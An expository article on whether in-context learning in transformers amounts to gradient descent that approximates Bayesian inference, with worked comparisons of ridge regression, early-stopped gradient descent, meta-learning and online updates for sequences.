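# Gradient descent as a tractable approximation to Bayesian inference in sequence models

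## What it means for gradient descent to approximate Bayesian inference

A sequence model predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Most sequence models now in use are transformers, neural networks whose main component is the attention layer, which lets each position in the sequence draw on information from other positions. When a prompt lists a few inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input, a trained transformer will often produce the right output, even for a rule that never came up in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model adapts to a new task from the examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed.

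Two explanations of in-context learning don't obviously fit together. The first is that a model trained on many tasks reaches the lowest possible average loss by predicting as a Bayesian statistician would, weighing every task that could have produced the prompt. The second, based on measurements, is that small transformers often predict as if they had fitted a model to the prompt's examples with a few steps of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves parameters a small step in the direction that lowers a loss fastest. Plain gradient descent doesn't represent a probability distribution over tasks, so it is unclear why it would appear if Bayesian prediction is optimal. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) suggests that gradient descent is the closest approximation to Bayesian inference that a network of limited size can compute.

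### A Bayesian predictor with two tasks

Suppose that every sequence follows one of two rules, y = x or y = −x, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to y. The hidden rule behind a sequence is its task, described here by a single weight w, which is either +1 or −1. The prior over tasks is the probability distribution that tasks come from, before anyone sees an example. In this case, each task has prior probability 1/2.

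Now one example arrives, with x = 1 and y = 1. It fits w = +1 perfectly and misses w = −1 by 2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable under the +1 task. The posterior, which is the distribution over tasks given the example, therefore puts probability 0.88 on w = +1 and 0.12 on w = −1. The Bayesian predictor averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. For a new input x = 2, the two tasks predict 2 and −2, and the weighted average is 1.52. Multiplying the input by the posterior mean of w, 0.76, gives the same number.

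On the same example, one gradient descent step of size η from w = 0, with half the squared error as the loss, gives a weight of ηy. With η = 0.76, this weight happens to equal the posterior mean. But if noise raises y to 3, the posterior mean rises only to 0.995, because no task has a weight above 1, while the same step size gives a weight of 2.28.

No single step size is right for every prompt, but one can be best on average. If the example's input is always 1, the best is η = 0.5, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.50 in the estimated weight, compared with about 0.45 for the Bayesian predictor and 1 for ignoring the example. A network limited to one such step would therefore still achieve most of the possible reduction in error, and training would tune its step size to bring it as close to the Bayesian answer as a linear function of y can get.

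### Why the loss has a Bayesian minimum

The claim that training favours the Bayesian predictor needs only a short proof. Write P for the prompt, f(x) for the correct output, M(P) for the model's prediction and m(P) for the conditional mean, the average of f(x) over everything that could have produced P. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M(P)-f(x))^2 \mid P\big] = (M(P)-m(P))^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(P)-f(x))^2 \mid P\big].$$

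The cross term vanishes because m(P) − f(x) averages to zero once P is fixed. The last term does not depend on the model. The error is therefore smallest when M(P) = m(P), which is the average of f(x) over tasks, weighted by the posterior.

Panwar and colleagues give the same result in an appendix by moving the minimisation inside the average over prompts. This step is valid only if one setting of the weights can give the best answer to every prompt, which is why the argument assumes unlimited capacity. Capacity is what a model can compute, and it depends mainly on the model's depth and width.

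Language models are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the item that came next. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) show that this loss, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, equals a constant plus the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior predictive distribution and the model's output. The posterior predictive distribution is the average of all the tasks' predictions, weighted by each task's posterior probability. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so if some setting of the network's weights reproduces the posterior predictive distribution, any setting that minimises the loss does too. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a corresponding result for a broad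 class of hidden-variable models and note that it holds for any network architecture.

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) separates two reasons why real networks fall short of this ideal. The architecture may be unable to represent a function close enough to the Bayesian predictor, or it may be able to represent one that training fails to find, because the number of training sequences is finite and the optimiser is imperfect. The hypothesis of Panwar and colleagues concerns the first reason, limited capacity.

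The proof also establishes only which outputs are best, so a network could compute them by any method, including gradient steps. For instance, when the prior and noise are both Gaussian, the posterior mean is the solution of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights), and gradient descent can minimise that penalised loss. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly adopts the Bayesian description and calls the gradient-descent interpretation complementary. The two explanations conflict only when the gradient steps end at a different answer from the Bayesian one.

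### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence comes from a design in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which trained transformers on prompts made of numbers. For each prompt, the experimenter draws a new function f from some family, such as the linear functions f(x) = w·x with Gaussian weights, then draws inputs independently and writes out x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. The network must predict the output at every position, so a single prompt tests it with no examples, then one, and so on up to the full length. Training minimises the squared error averaged over these positions.

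Since f keeps changing, the weights cannot store the answer, but they can store what the functions have in common and a procedure for using the examples. The experimenter also knows the prior exactly, having written it, whereas nobody knows the exact prior for the text that language models train on. For simple families of functions, the experimenter can therefore calculate the Bayesian predictions and compare them with the transformer's.

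Some results agreed with Bayesian inference and others with gradient descent. The trained transformer gave the correct output for linear functions with 20-dimensional inputs after 20 examples, which is enough to determine w. Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer model for 500,000 steps and found close agreement with the exact posterior mean in the families where they could compute it. But when Garg and colleagues drew f from the class of two-layer neural networks, the transformer performed very much like a network fitted to the prompt's examples by gradient descent. Transformers with one or a few layers agreed with gradient descent even on linear regression, according to *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) and *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022).

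### Training the weights and descending inside a prompt

"Gradient descent" refers to two different processes in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. The first trains the network. In the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates each step from a random part of the data), adjusted the attention weights after each batch of newly drawn regression tasks. This training ended before the model was tested. The second process, if it occurs, takes place within the trained network as it processes a single prompt, while its weights stay fixed.

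How could a frozen network descend a gradient? Take linear regression with N examples and a model that starts with all its weights at zero. After one gradient step of size η, the prediction for a new input x is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This is a sum of the earlier outputs, each multiplied by the similarity between its input and the new one. A linear self-attention layer, which is an attention layer without the usual softmax normalisation, computes sums of this form. It can therefore change the prediction as a parameter update would, without changing any parameters. In a follow-up paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) call the training of the weights base-optimization and the process inside the prompt mesa-optimization, a term they take from Hubinger and colleagues. They write that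 the parameters of the inner model are held in the transformer's activations, which they call its short-term memory.

Training and in-context learning have different data and different unknowns, and therefore different posteriors. In training, the data are the training set and the unknown is the weights, or the function the network computes. Inside a prompt, the data are the examples shown and the unknown is the task. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) concerns only the training posterior. It analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves toward an optimum and then fluctuates around it, and argues that with suitable settings these fluctuations approximate draws from a posterior over parameters. The argument depends on randomness in the gradient estimates, which is absent when a frozen transformer takes a gradient step over all the examples in its prompt.

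Conversely, training a network by gradient descent is no reason to expect the network itself to perform gradient descent. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a certain condition on the data, training produces a transformer that takes one gradient step on a least-squares problem in its context. It also proves that when the data don't meet that condition, the trained transformer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

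Hand-built weights leave a similar gap. They show that a transformer can run gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues object that a pretrained model may not work the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues checked this for a single linear attention layer. They trained the layer and found that its weights matched their construction, up to rescalings that have no effect. But they expected their findings on linear attention to explain only "a limited part of a complex process" in transformers generally.

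### The hypothesis of Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal

In a section on apparent deviations from Bayesian prediction, Panwar and colleagues propose that transformers appear to do gradient descent because it "may be providing the best approximation to Bayesian inference within the capacity constraints". The hypothesis is that a limited transformer's predictions resemble those of gradient descent, and that no other computation of the same size would come closer to the Bayesian predictor. Researchers can check the first part by comparing predictions, but checking the second would require comparing gradient descent with everything else that a network of that depth and width could compute. The passage reports no experiment designed to test the hypothesis and relies on three supports.

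*Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, and found a strong correlation. The study is about training weights on a data set, so it offers at most an analogy for how models respond to prompts.

Another argument for the approximation is that gradient descent reaches the global minimum on convex problems, whose loss has no misleading local minima. Panwar and colleagues conclude that more steps bring it closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor. This follows only if the minimum of the loss on the prompt's examples is the Bayesian answer. It is in noise-free linear regression with enough examples, because only one weight vector fits them. With noise, the minimum can be much worse than the Bayesian answer. In the two-task example above, gradient descent run to the end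 returns w = y, whose mean squared error is 1, twice the error of the best single step and no better than ignoring the example. In such cases, gradient descent needs a constraint, such as early stopping (ending it before the loss reaches its minimum) or a penalty that matches the prior.

Only the remaining evidence is about the right process. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that several transformer layers can simulate several gradient steps on linear regression, and Akyürek and colleagues showed that transformers converge towards Bayesian inference as their capacity grows. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, though linear regression is a narrow basis for a general claim. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that trained transformers can outperform plain gradient descent by learning an iterative correction for curvature, which changes how far the model moves in different directions. If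 the hypothesis is true, we would expect a network to use spare capacity to predict better, but these transformers did so by departing from plain gradient descent. The hypothesis covers such networks only if "gradient descent" means a family of gradient-based methods.

### What makes an approximation tractable

Written out in full, the posterior predictive distribution for an output y, given an input x and a set of examples D, is an integral over all tasks t:

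$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, t)\, p(t \mid D)\, dt.$$

The integral has a closed form for some priors, such as Gaussian processes, but Müller and colleagues point out that in most cases it can only be approximated. Where no exact formula was available, Panwar and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior with many random samples. Where the sampling did not converge, they used strong conventional methods instead.

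One of their experiments shows how quickly the required computation grows. Each function was a weighted sum of 10 terms chosen from 55, and there are about 29 billion ways to choose them. An exact Bayesian predictor would have to solve a regression for every choice and average the solutions, so the researchers used a transformer trained on the full distribution in its place. *Universal priors* (2026) avoids this problem by limiting the prior to a few components, which makes the exact estimator easy to compute, and finds that its pretrained transformer comes remarkably close to that estimator.

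A gradient step takes very little computation by comparison. For a linear model with 20 examples in 20 dimensions, it takes about 400 multiplications to compute the current predictions and about 400 more to turn the errors into an update, and this count is the same for any prior. The number of steps also matters, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a prediction.

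An integral that is hard to evaluate can still be easy for a network to approximate. Müller and colleagues trained transformers on data sampled from priors for which the posterior predictive distribution has no closed form. In one test, on Gaussian processes with unknown hyperparameters, the network came closer to the true distribution than either of two standard methods and was more than 200 times faster than the quicker of them. It needed only a single forward pass and never evaluated the integral, because it had learned the approximation during training. The lack of a closed form therefore does not by itself lead a network to use gradient descent.

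In linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, by contrast, the posterior mean has an exact formula that any statistics package can evaluate, yet shallow transformers still follow gradient descent. The formula requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs. The later paper by von Oswald and colleagues shows that linear attention layers can approximate the effect of this inverse, with an error that shrinks as layers are added. A shallow network has too few layers to approximate it accurately.

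## Exact results for linear regression

Linear regression is the easiest place to compare gradient descent with the Bayesian predictor because both have exact solutions. The Bayesian solution is a matrix formula that a shallow network struggles to compute, but we can calculate the gap between it and gradient descent without training a network.

A task is a vector w of d weights. The inputs of the prompt's N examples form the rows of a matrix X, and their outputs form a vector y, with y = Xw + noise. The noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance σ², and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance τ². This prior is isotropic, meaning that it is the same in every direction of weight space.

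### Ridge regression as the posterior mean

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of w by the probability of the observed outputs given w. The negative logarithm of that product is

$$-\log p(w \mid X, y) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying by 2σ² and dropping the constant doesn't move the minimum, and it turns the expression into the ridge regression loss:

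$$\|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Its gradient is zero at

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

This gives the peak of the posterior, whereas the Bayesian predictor uses the mean. The two are the same here because the log posterior is quadratic in w, which makes the posterior Gaussian, and a Gaussian peaks at its mean. The penalty λ grows with the noise and shrinks as the prior widens.

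Akyürek and colleagues used this formula as the benchmark for transformers trained on noisy data. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) derives it from a more general formula, which gives the posterior mean for any prior as a ratio of two integrals over w. With a Gaussian prior, the ratio reduces to the ridge formula. If the prior allows only a finite list of weight vectors, as in the two-task example, the ratio is not linear in y, so no version of ridge regression reproduces it.

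### How much of the least-squares solution each method keeps

Ordinary least squares minimises the squared error on the examples with no penalty. Ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent both shrink its solution towards zero, by different amounts along different eigenvectors of XᵀX. The eigenvalue s of an eigenvector is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along it, so it measures how much information the examples carry about the weight in that direction. The least-squares estimate of that weight has noise of variance σ²/s.

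Ridge regression keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of that estimate. For gradient descent, take half the summed squared error as the loss and start from zero. (The η here corresponds to η/N in the one-step formula given earlier, which averaged over the examples.) Each step of size η closes a fraction ηs of the remaining distance to the least-squares estimate, so t steps keep

$$1 - (1 - \eta s)^t.$$

Both fractions are larger for directions with larger eigenvalues, but they rise at different rates.

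To price the difference, suppose a method keeps a fraction g in some direction. Its expected squared error there is

$$\tau^2(1-g)^2 + g^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{s}.$$

The first term is the error from shrinking a real weight, and the second is the error from the noise that remains after shrinking. The sum is smallest at the Bayesian fraction g* = s/(s + λ), where it equals σ²/(s + λ). Any other value of g increases the sum by (τ² + σ²/s)(g − g*)².

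For a prompt where XᵀX has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and both variances are 1, λ = 1. The Bayesian predictor multiplies the least-squares estimate by 0.8 in the steep direction (s = 4) and by 0.5 in the shallow one (s = 1). Its errors in these directions are 0.2 and 0.5, for a total of 0.700. The table compares this predictor with gradient descent at η = 0.2, run either on the plain squared error or on the ridge loss (again halved).

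| Steps | Error, plain loss | Error, ridge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.703 |
| 10 | 1.058 | 0.700 |
| At convergence | 1.250 | 0.700 |

Three steps of gradient descent are best on the plain loss. The fraction kept after three steps is 0.488 in the shallow direction, almost exactly the Bayesian fraction, but 0.992 in the steep direction, where the Bayesian fraction is 0.8. Nearly all of the excess error comes from the steep direction, because gradient descent fits the noise there before it has made enough progress in the shallow direction. After the third step, it starts to overfit in the shallow direction too.

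The step size matters as much as the number of steps. The best single step for this prompt has size 0.227 and leaves an error of 0.864. Two steps of size 0.346 leave an error of 0.714, only 2% above the Bayesian error. In the steep direction, the first of these steps overshoots to 1.38 times the least-squares estimate, and the second brings it back to 0.85 times. This step size is tuned to the prompt's eigenvalues, which change with the inputs, but a trained network with a fixed step size has to use the same one on every prompt.

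### When the two answers are identical

The last column of the table shows gradient descent on the ridge loss, whose minimum is exactly the posterior mean. Gradient descent on this loss therefore converges to the Bayesian answer for any inputs, provided the step size is small enough. But the penalty doesn't affect the first step from zero, because the gradient of λ‖w‖² is zero there, so the first row after the start has the same error in both columns. A network limited to one gradient step from zero can therefore benefit from the right penalty only through the choice of step size.

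Gradient descent also matches the posterior mean in the limit of noiseless data. As σ² goes to zero, so does λ, and the Bayesian fraction s/(s + λ) goes to 1 for every direction with a positive eigenvalue. In directions orthogonal to all the inputs, s is zero and the posterior mean stays at zero. Gradient descent from zero, run to convergence on the unregularized loss, reaches the same solution. If there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit the prompt perfectly, and both methods select the one with the smallest norm.

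The match between gradient descent and Bayesian inference depends on the isotropic prior. Suppose a prompt contains one noiseless example with x = (1, 1) and y = 2. Gradient descent from zero ends at w = (1, 1), which is also the posterior mean if both weights have the same prior variance. If the prior variances are 4 and 1, the posterior mean is (1.6, 0.4), because the first weight is more likely to be large. Gradient descent still ends at (1, 1), which fits the example equally well but doesn't account for the difference in prior variance.

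With equal eigenvalues, a single step is enough even when the data are noisy. If every direction has eigenvalue s, a step of size 1/(s + λ) keeps exactly the fraction s/(s + λ) in each. In the worked example, λ = 1 and the steep direction has s = 4, so the right step size for that direction is 0.2 and the first step in the table was already exact there. Eigenvalues are nearly equal when the inputs are isotropic and the examples far outnumber the weights, because XᵀX is then close to N times the identity matrix. The best step size is about 1/(N + λ) in this case, so it has to shrink as the prompt gets longer.

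When the eigenvalues are unequal, one step can still be exact with preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix so that different directions get different step sizes. The required matrix is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, the inverse that the gradient method was meant to avoid computing. A fixed matrix can only approximate this inverse on average over prompts. Proofs about attention layers use one-step descent with such a fixed matrix.

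### How far early stopping can be from ridge regression

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows how large the mismatch can get outside these special cases for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. After total time T (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), gradient flow keeps a fraction 1 − exp(−Ts) of the least-squares estimate. No choice of T makes this equal to s/(s + λ) for every s, but the two curves are similar when T = 1/λ.

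The proof uses two inequalities. With u = Ts, ridge regression keeps a fraction u/(1 + u) and gradient flow keeps 1 − e⁻ᵘ. Since e⁻ᵘ is never more than 1/(1 + u), gradient flow never shrinks more than ridge regression, so its error from shrinking is never larger. Gradient flow lets more noise through, but 1 − e⁻ᵘ is at most 1.2985 times u/(1 + u). Noise enters the error squared, so gradient flow's error from noise is at most 1.6862 times that of ridge regression. The same bound therefore holds for the total error at the matched setting, and the paper's summary rounds it to 1.69.

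The bound holds for the error in the weights and for the prediction error at inputs already seen, whatever the inputs, true weights and stopping time. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over an isotropic prior and leave open whether it holds for every fixed weight vector.

It also concerns matched settings, which may not be the best for either method. If the weights come from an isotropic prior and each method uses its own best setting, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.2147. For typical inputs, it is well below that upper limit. With 500 examples, 1,000 weights and Gaussian inputs, the ratio of the two lowest errors was 1.0036. In the example with eigenvalues 4 and 1, stopping gradient flow at the best time leaves an error of 0.720, 3% above the Bayesian error.

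These results support the idea that gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference well, but they carry over to ordinary gradient descent only when the steps are small, and a transformer with a few layers can take only a few steps. In the same example, the error of the best single step is 1.23 times the Bayesian error, which is outside the range for a tuned gradient flow. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the best single step has an error of 0.990, compared with a Bayesian error of 0.510, because a step large enough to make progress in the shallow direction would greatly overshoot in the steep one.

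The average error of ridge regression depends only on the means and variances of the weights and noise, so the upper limit of 1.2147 also holds for non-Gaussian priors. But ridge regression is the Bayesian predictor only in the Gaussian case. For other priors, the bound compares gradient descent only with the best ridge estimate, and the posterior mean may be more accurate than both.

Gradient descent with momentum, in which each update carries over part of the previous one, has tighter proven bounds relative to ridge regression than plain gradient descent. In the same continuous-time limit, *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) proves a ratio of at most 1.54 at matched settings and between 1 and 1.035 with optimal tuning. These upper limits don't show that momentum is closer to ridge regression on every problem, but they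 make it hard to argue that plain gradient descent is the best available approximation for a network that can remember its previous update.

*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) compares the two methods in the table above in a more general setting, with many weights and many examples. It finds that gradient descent on a ridge loss with the best penalty can be nearly statistically efficient if it runs long enough, but that early stopping alone cannot, even with the best stopping time. In the example, the error is 0.700 with the ridge penalty and 0.746 with early stopping alone.

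*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that with comparable regularisation, the excess error of gradient descent is always at most a constant factor times that of ridge regression, while ridge regression can be polynomially worse even with the best penalty. This is consistent with ridge regression being the Bayesian predictor under an isotropic prior, because it is optimal only on average over that prior, and the paper compares the methods for each true weight vector separately. If the true weights lie mostly in steep directions, it is best to fit those directions almost completely, and ridge regression shrinks them too much. A Bayesian who expected such tasks would use a different prior and would not arrive at ridge regression.

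Similar comparisons exist beyond least squares. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general method for relating an optimiser's steps to an explicit penalty. The method also covers mirror descent, a variant of gradient descent that measures distance differently. Its inequalities are coarser than those for linear regression.

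### Early stopping as a prior

Early-stopped gradient descent can also be read as exact Bayesian inference with a different prior. Ali and colleagues prove that each step of gradient descent from zero is the unique solution of a penalised least-squares problem, as long as ηs is below 1 in every direction. A quadratic penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the prior variance that makes t steps the exact posterior mean is

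$$v_t(s) = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\left[(1-\eta s)^{-t} - 1\right].$$

In the worked example, one step gives the correct answer under a prior where the weight has variance 1 in the steep direction and 0.25 in the shallow one. Three steps give the correct answer under a prior with variances 31 and 0.95. The true variances are both 1. More steps correspond to a wider prior, and the prior widens much faster in steep directions. When s is close to zero, the formula gives a variance of about σ²ηt, which equals τ² when ηt = 1/λ, the setting at which Ali and colleagues match the two methods.

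Gradient flow stopped early is the unique Bayesian estimate for some prior, so no other estimate does at least as well for every possible weight vector and better for some. Ridge regression beats it only on tasks that resemble the isotropic prior.

But the prior in this correspondence depends on the inputs in the prompt, because v depends on s, whereas a real prior describes the tasks before anyone sees an example. If a different prompt had large inputs along the direction that was shallow before, the implied prior would allow large weights there. Each prompt has some prior that makes early stopping exact, but in general no single prior does so for all prompts. A sequence model is trained on many tasks drawn from one fixed prior, so its gradient steps could be "Bayesian" in this sense and still be far from the optimum.

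### The starting point as a prior mean

So far both methods have shrunk towards zero. Gradient descent does so because it starts there, and the Bayesian predictor does so because the prior has mean zero. If gradient descent starts at w₀ instead, its estimate after t steps in a direction with eigenvalue s is

$$(1-\eta s)^t\, w_0 + \left[1-(1-\eta s)^t\right] w_{\mathrm{LS}},$$

where w_LS is the least-squares estimate. With a prior mean of m, the posterior mean is

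$$\frac{\lambda}{s+\lambda}\, m + \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\, w_{\mathrm{LS}}.$$

Both are weighted averages of a default value and the value that best fits the data. Where the examples carry no information, s is zero, and each method stays at its default. A tutorial by RBC Borealis gives the corresponding formula for gradient flow from any starting point and shows that the smallest eigenvalue largely determines how long convergence takes. The starting point's influence therefore lasts longest in the directions where the prompt is least informative, which is also where a prior should matter most.

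Starting gradient descent far from the prior mean increases the error substantially. Suppose that in the worked example both weights have prior mean 2 instead of 0, still with variance 1. Three steps from the prior mean leave the same error as before, 0.746, while three steps from zero leave 1.795. Taking more steps from zero reduces the influence of the starting point, but even the best stopping time, eight steps, leaves an error of 1.083. In the standard experiments the prior over weights has mean zero, so a network that descends from zero already starts at the prior mean.

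### Gradient-based meta-learning as hierarchical Bayes

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) used this correspondence to explain model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method that predates the work on in-context learning in transformers. MAML, which Finn and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. For each training task, it takes one or a few gradient steps from a shared starting point θ, using a small sample of the task's data. It then adjusts θ to reduce the adapted network's loss on other data from the same task. Unlike in-context learning, MAML changes the network's weights when it adapts to a task.

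In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each task has its own parameters φ, drawn from a prior that depends on shared parameters θ. Empirical Bayes fits this prior by choosing the θ that makes the data from all the tasks most probable. This requires an integral over φ for every task, which is usually intractable. Grant and colleagues approximate each integral using a single estimate of φ. If that estimate comes from a gradient step starting at θ, the result is MAML's training objective.

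For linear regression, Grant and colleagues use a theorem that Santos proved in 1996 to show that k gradient steps from θ give the exact maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the peak of the posterior, under a Gaussian prior with mean θ. The covariance of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs, in agreement with the formula for v above. MAML therefore learns the mean of its prior from the training tasks, while the covariance is largely a by-product of the gradient descent procedure. Grant and colleagues point out that also learning a preconditioning matrix would give some control over the covariance, since the matrix can encode which parameters tend to vary together from task to task.

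Their argument is weaker for more realistic models. For a nonlinear network, they concede that the result of a few gradient steps is "not necessarily the global mode of a posterior". They interpret it instead as the peak of an implicit posterior, which is hard to test because nobody can write down the prior. A single estimate also discards the width of the posterior, which matters when the examples leave several tasks plausible.

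To restore some of that width, they put a Gaussian around the adapted parameters and set its spread from the curvature of the loss. On a toy problem with sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, functions sampled from this Gaussian disagreed more when the examples were less informative, as they should. On miniImageNet, a standard image-classification test in which the model sees one example of each of five new classes, accuracy rose from 48.70% to 49.40%. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.8 points either side, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

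### Why a convex loss is not enough

Panwar and colleagues argued from convexity that more gradient steps must bring a model closer to the Bayesian predictor. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) later summarised this argument as a reason to think that larger transformers are Bayesian because they can take more steps of gradient descent.

This fails when the minimum of the loss is not the Bayesian answer, as in the two-task example. On the plain loss in the table above, a deeper network that used its extra layers to take more than three steps would get worse.

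Gradient descent on the negative logarithm of the posterior, which includes the right penalty, gives the Bayesian predictor when the weights and noise are Gaussian. The loss is then the ridge loss. This fails in general because the loss is lowest at the posterior's peak, or mode, while the Bayesian predictor under squared error is the posterior mean. *Regularizing Bayesian Predictive Regressions* (2016) notes that the mean minimises expected squared error, while the mode minimises 0–1 loss, which counts all misses equally, whatever their size.

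Sparse tasks, in which most weights are close to zero, show how much this can matter. A common prior for them is the Laplace distribution, with density ½e^(−|w|), which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Take a single weight and one example with x = 1 and noise of variance 1. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-w)^2 + |w| + \text{constant}.$$

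This loss is convex, and the lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, minimises it. When y = 1, the plain squared error has its minimum at w = 1 and the lasso loss has its minimum at w = 0, while the posterior mean is 0.50. Descending to the minimum therefore ends about 0.5 above the posterior mean with the squared error and about 0.5 below it with the lasso loss.

When the weights are drawn from this prior, the posterior mean has an expected squared error of about 0.63. The lasso estimate has an error of 0.71, even though its penalty comes from the correct prior. A single gradient step of size 2/3 on the loss without a penalty has an error of 0.67. So one step on the unpenalized loss comes closer to the Bayesian predictor than fully minimizing the loss that includes the prior.

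Early stopping can't close the remaining gap. From a fixed starting point, any fixed number of gradient steps on the plain squared error gives an estimate that is linear in y, so starting from zero it keeps the same fraction of every observation. The posterior mean is nonlinear in y. It keeps 48% of an observation of 0.5 and 68% of an observation of 3, because a large output is better evidence that the weight is one of the few large ones.

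When a signal is observed directly with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior is also the solution to some penalised least-squares problem. *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) reviews and extends the results showing this. The penalty looks like the logarithm of a prior, but generally not of the prior that generated the data. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) concludes that a penalty should not be read as a statement of belief, because a method can use the "wrong" prior in its penalty and still return the correct posterior mean.

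In principle, then, a network could reach the Bayesian answer to such a problem by descending a suitable loss, but that loss is hard to find. *Bayesian l0-regularized Least Squares* (2017) explains how to solve for the penalty from the marginal distribution of the observations, the distribution of y averaged over all tasks. Calculating that distribution means integrating over the prior, so deriving the loss this way requires the same integral that gradient descent was meant to avoid. A network might instead learn a useful penalty from its training tasks, but convexity gives no reason to expect that it will.

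## Exact results for token sequences and time series

The order of the examples in a regression prompt doesn't affect the posterior. In text and time series, the order carries information, and a model has to revise its prediction after every item. Gradient descent can still match the Bayesian predictor exactly in some of these problems, but the right step size depends on how many items have been processed.

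### One gradient step per observation

Suppose a sequence consists of noisy measurements of a single constant w, with the same Gaussian prior and noise as in the regression problem. With λ again the ratio of noise variance to prior variance, the posterior mean after t measurements is

$$m_t = \frac{y_1 + \dots + y_t}{t + \lambda}.$$

The prior has the same effect as λ extra measurements that all came out as zero. Multiplying through by t + λ and separating off the newest measurement gives

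$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t+\lambda}\,(y_t - m_{t-1}).$$

The bracketed term is the negative gradient of half the squared error on the newest measurement. Online gradient descent, which takes one step per observation, therefore reproduces the posterior mean at every position if it starts from zero and uses step size 1/(t + λ). With λ = 1 and measurements of 2, 4 and 3, both methods give estimates of 1, 2 and 2.25.

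A constant step size doesn't work here, because noise in each new measurement keeps moving the estimate. With a step size of 0.1 and both variances equal to 1, the error variance never falls below 1/19. The Bayesian predictor reaches that error variance after 18 measurements and keeps improving.

The same recursion applies to tokens, the discrete items that make up a text. If each token is drawn independently from an unknown distribution over d symbols, and the prior is uniform over these distributions, the posterior mean for a symbol seen c times in t tokens is (c + 1)/(t + d). Online gradient descent gives exactly this answer if it starts from 1/d, uses step size 1/(t + d), and treats each token as 1 when the symbol appears and 0 when it doesn't. For a coin, one head moves the estimated probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The match requires a prior under which the posterior mean is linear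 in the counts, but it doesn't require Gaussian noise.

### Tracking a quantity that drifts

Now let the quantity itself change, by adding an independent Gaussian step of variance q between measurements. The Kalman filter, the standard exact algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity in a linear system with Gaussian noise, computes the posterior mean. It keeps an estimate m and an error variance V, and at each measurement it calculates

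$$V_t^- = V_{t-1} + q, \qquad K_t = \frac{V_t^-}{V_t^- + \sigma^2},$$

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K_t\,(y_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad V_t = (1-K_t)\,V_t^-.$$

The update of m is again a gradient step, with the gain K as its step size. K is 1/(t + λ) without drift, but with drift it levels off above zero because old measurements go out of date.

When the noise variance is 1, the drift variance is 1/2 and the prior variance just before the first measurement is 1, the gain is exactly 1/2 at every position. Gradient descent with a constant step size of 1/2 is then the Bayesian predictor, and its error variance stays at 0.5. The schedule 1/(t + 1), which would be exact if the measured quantity were constant, has an error variance of 1.68 after ten measurements, and this keeps growing. The right schedule depends on the prior over how the world changes, and a model could learn that only from its training sequences.

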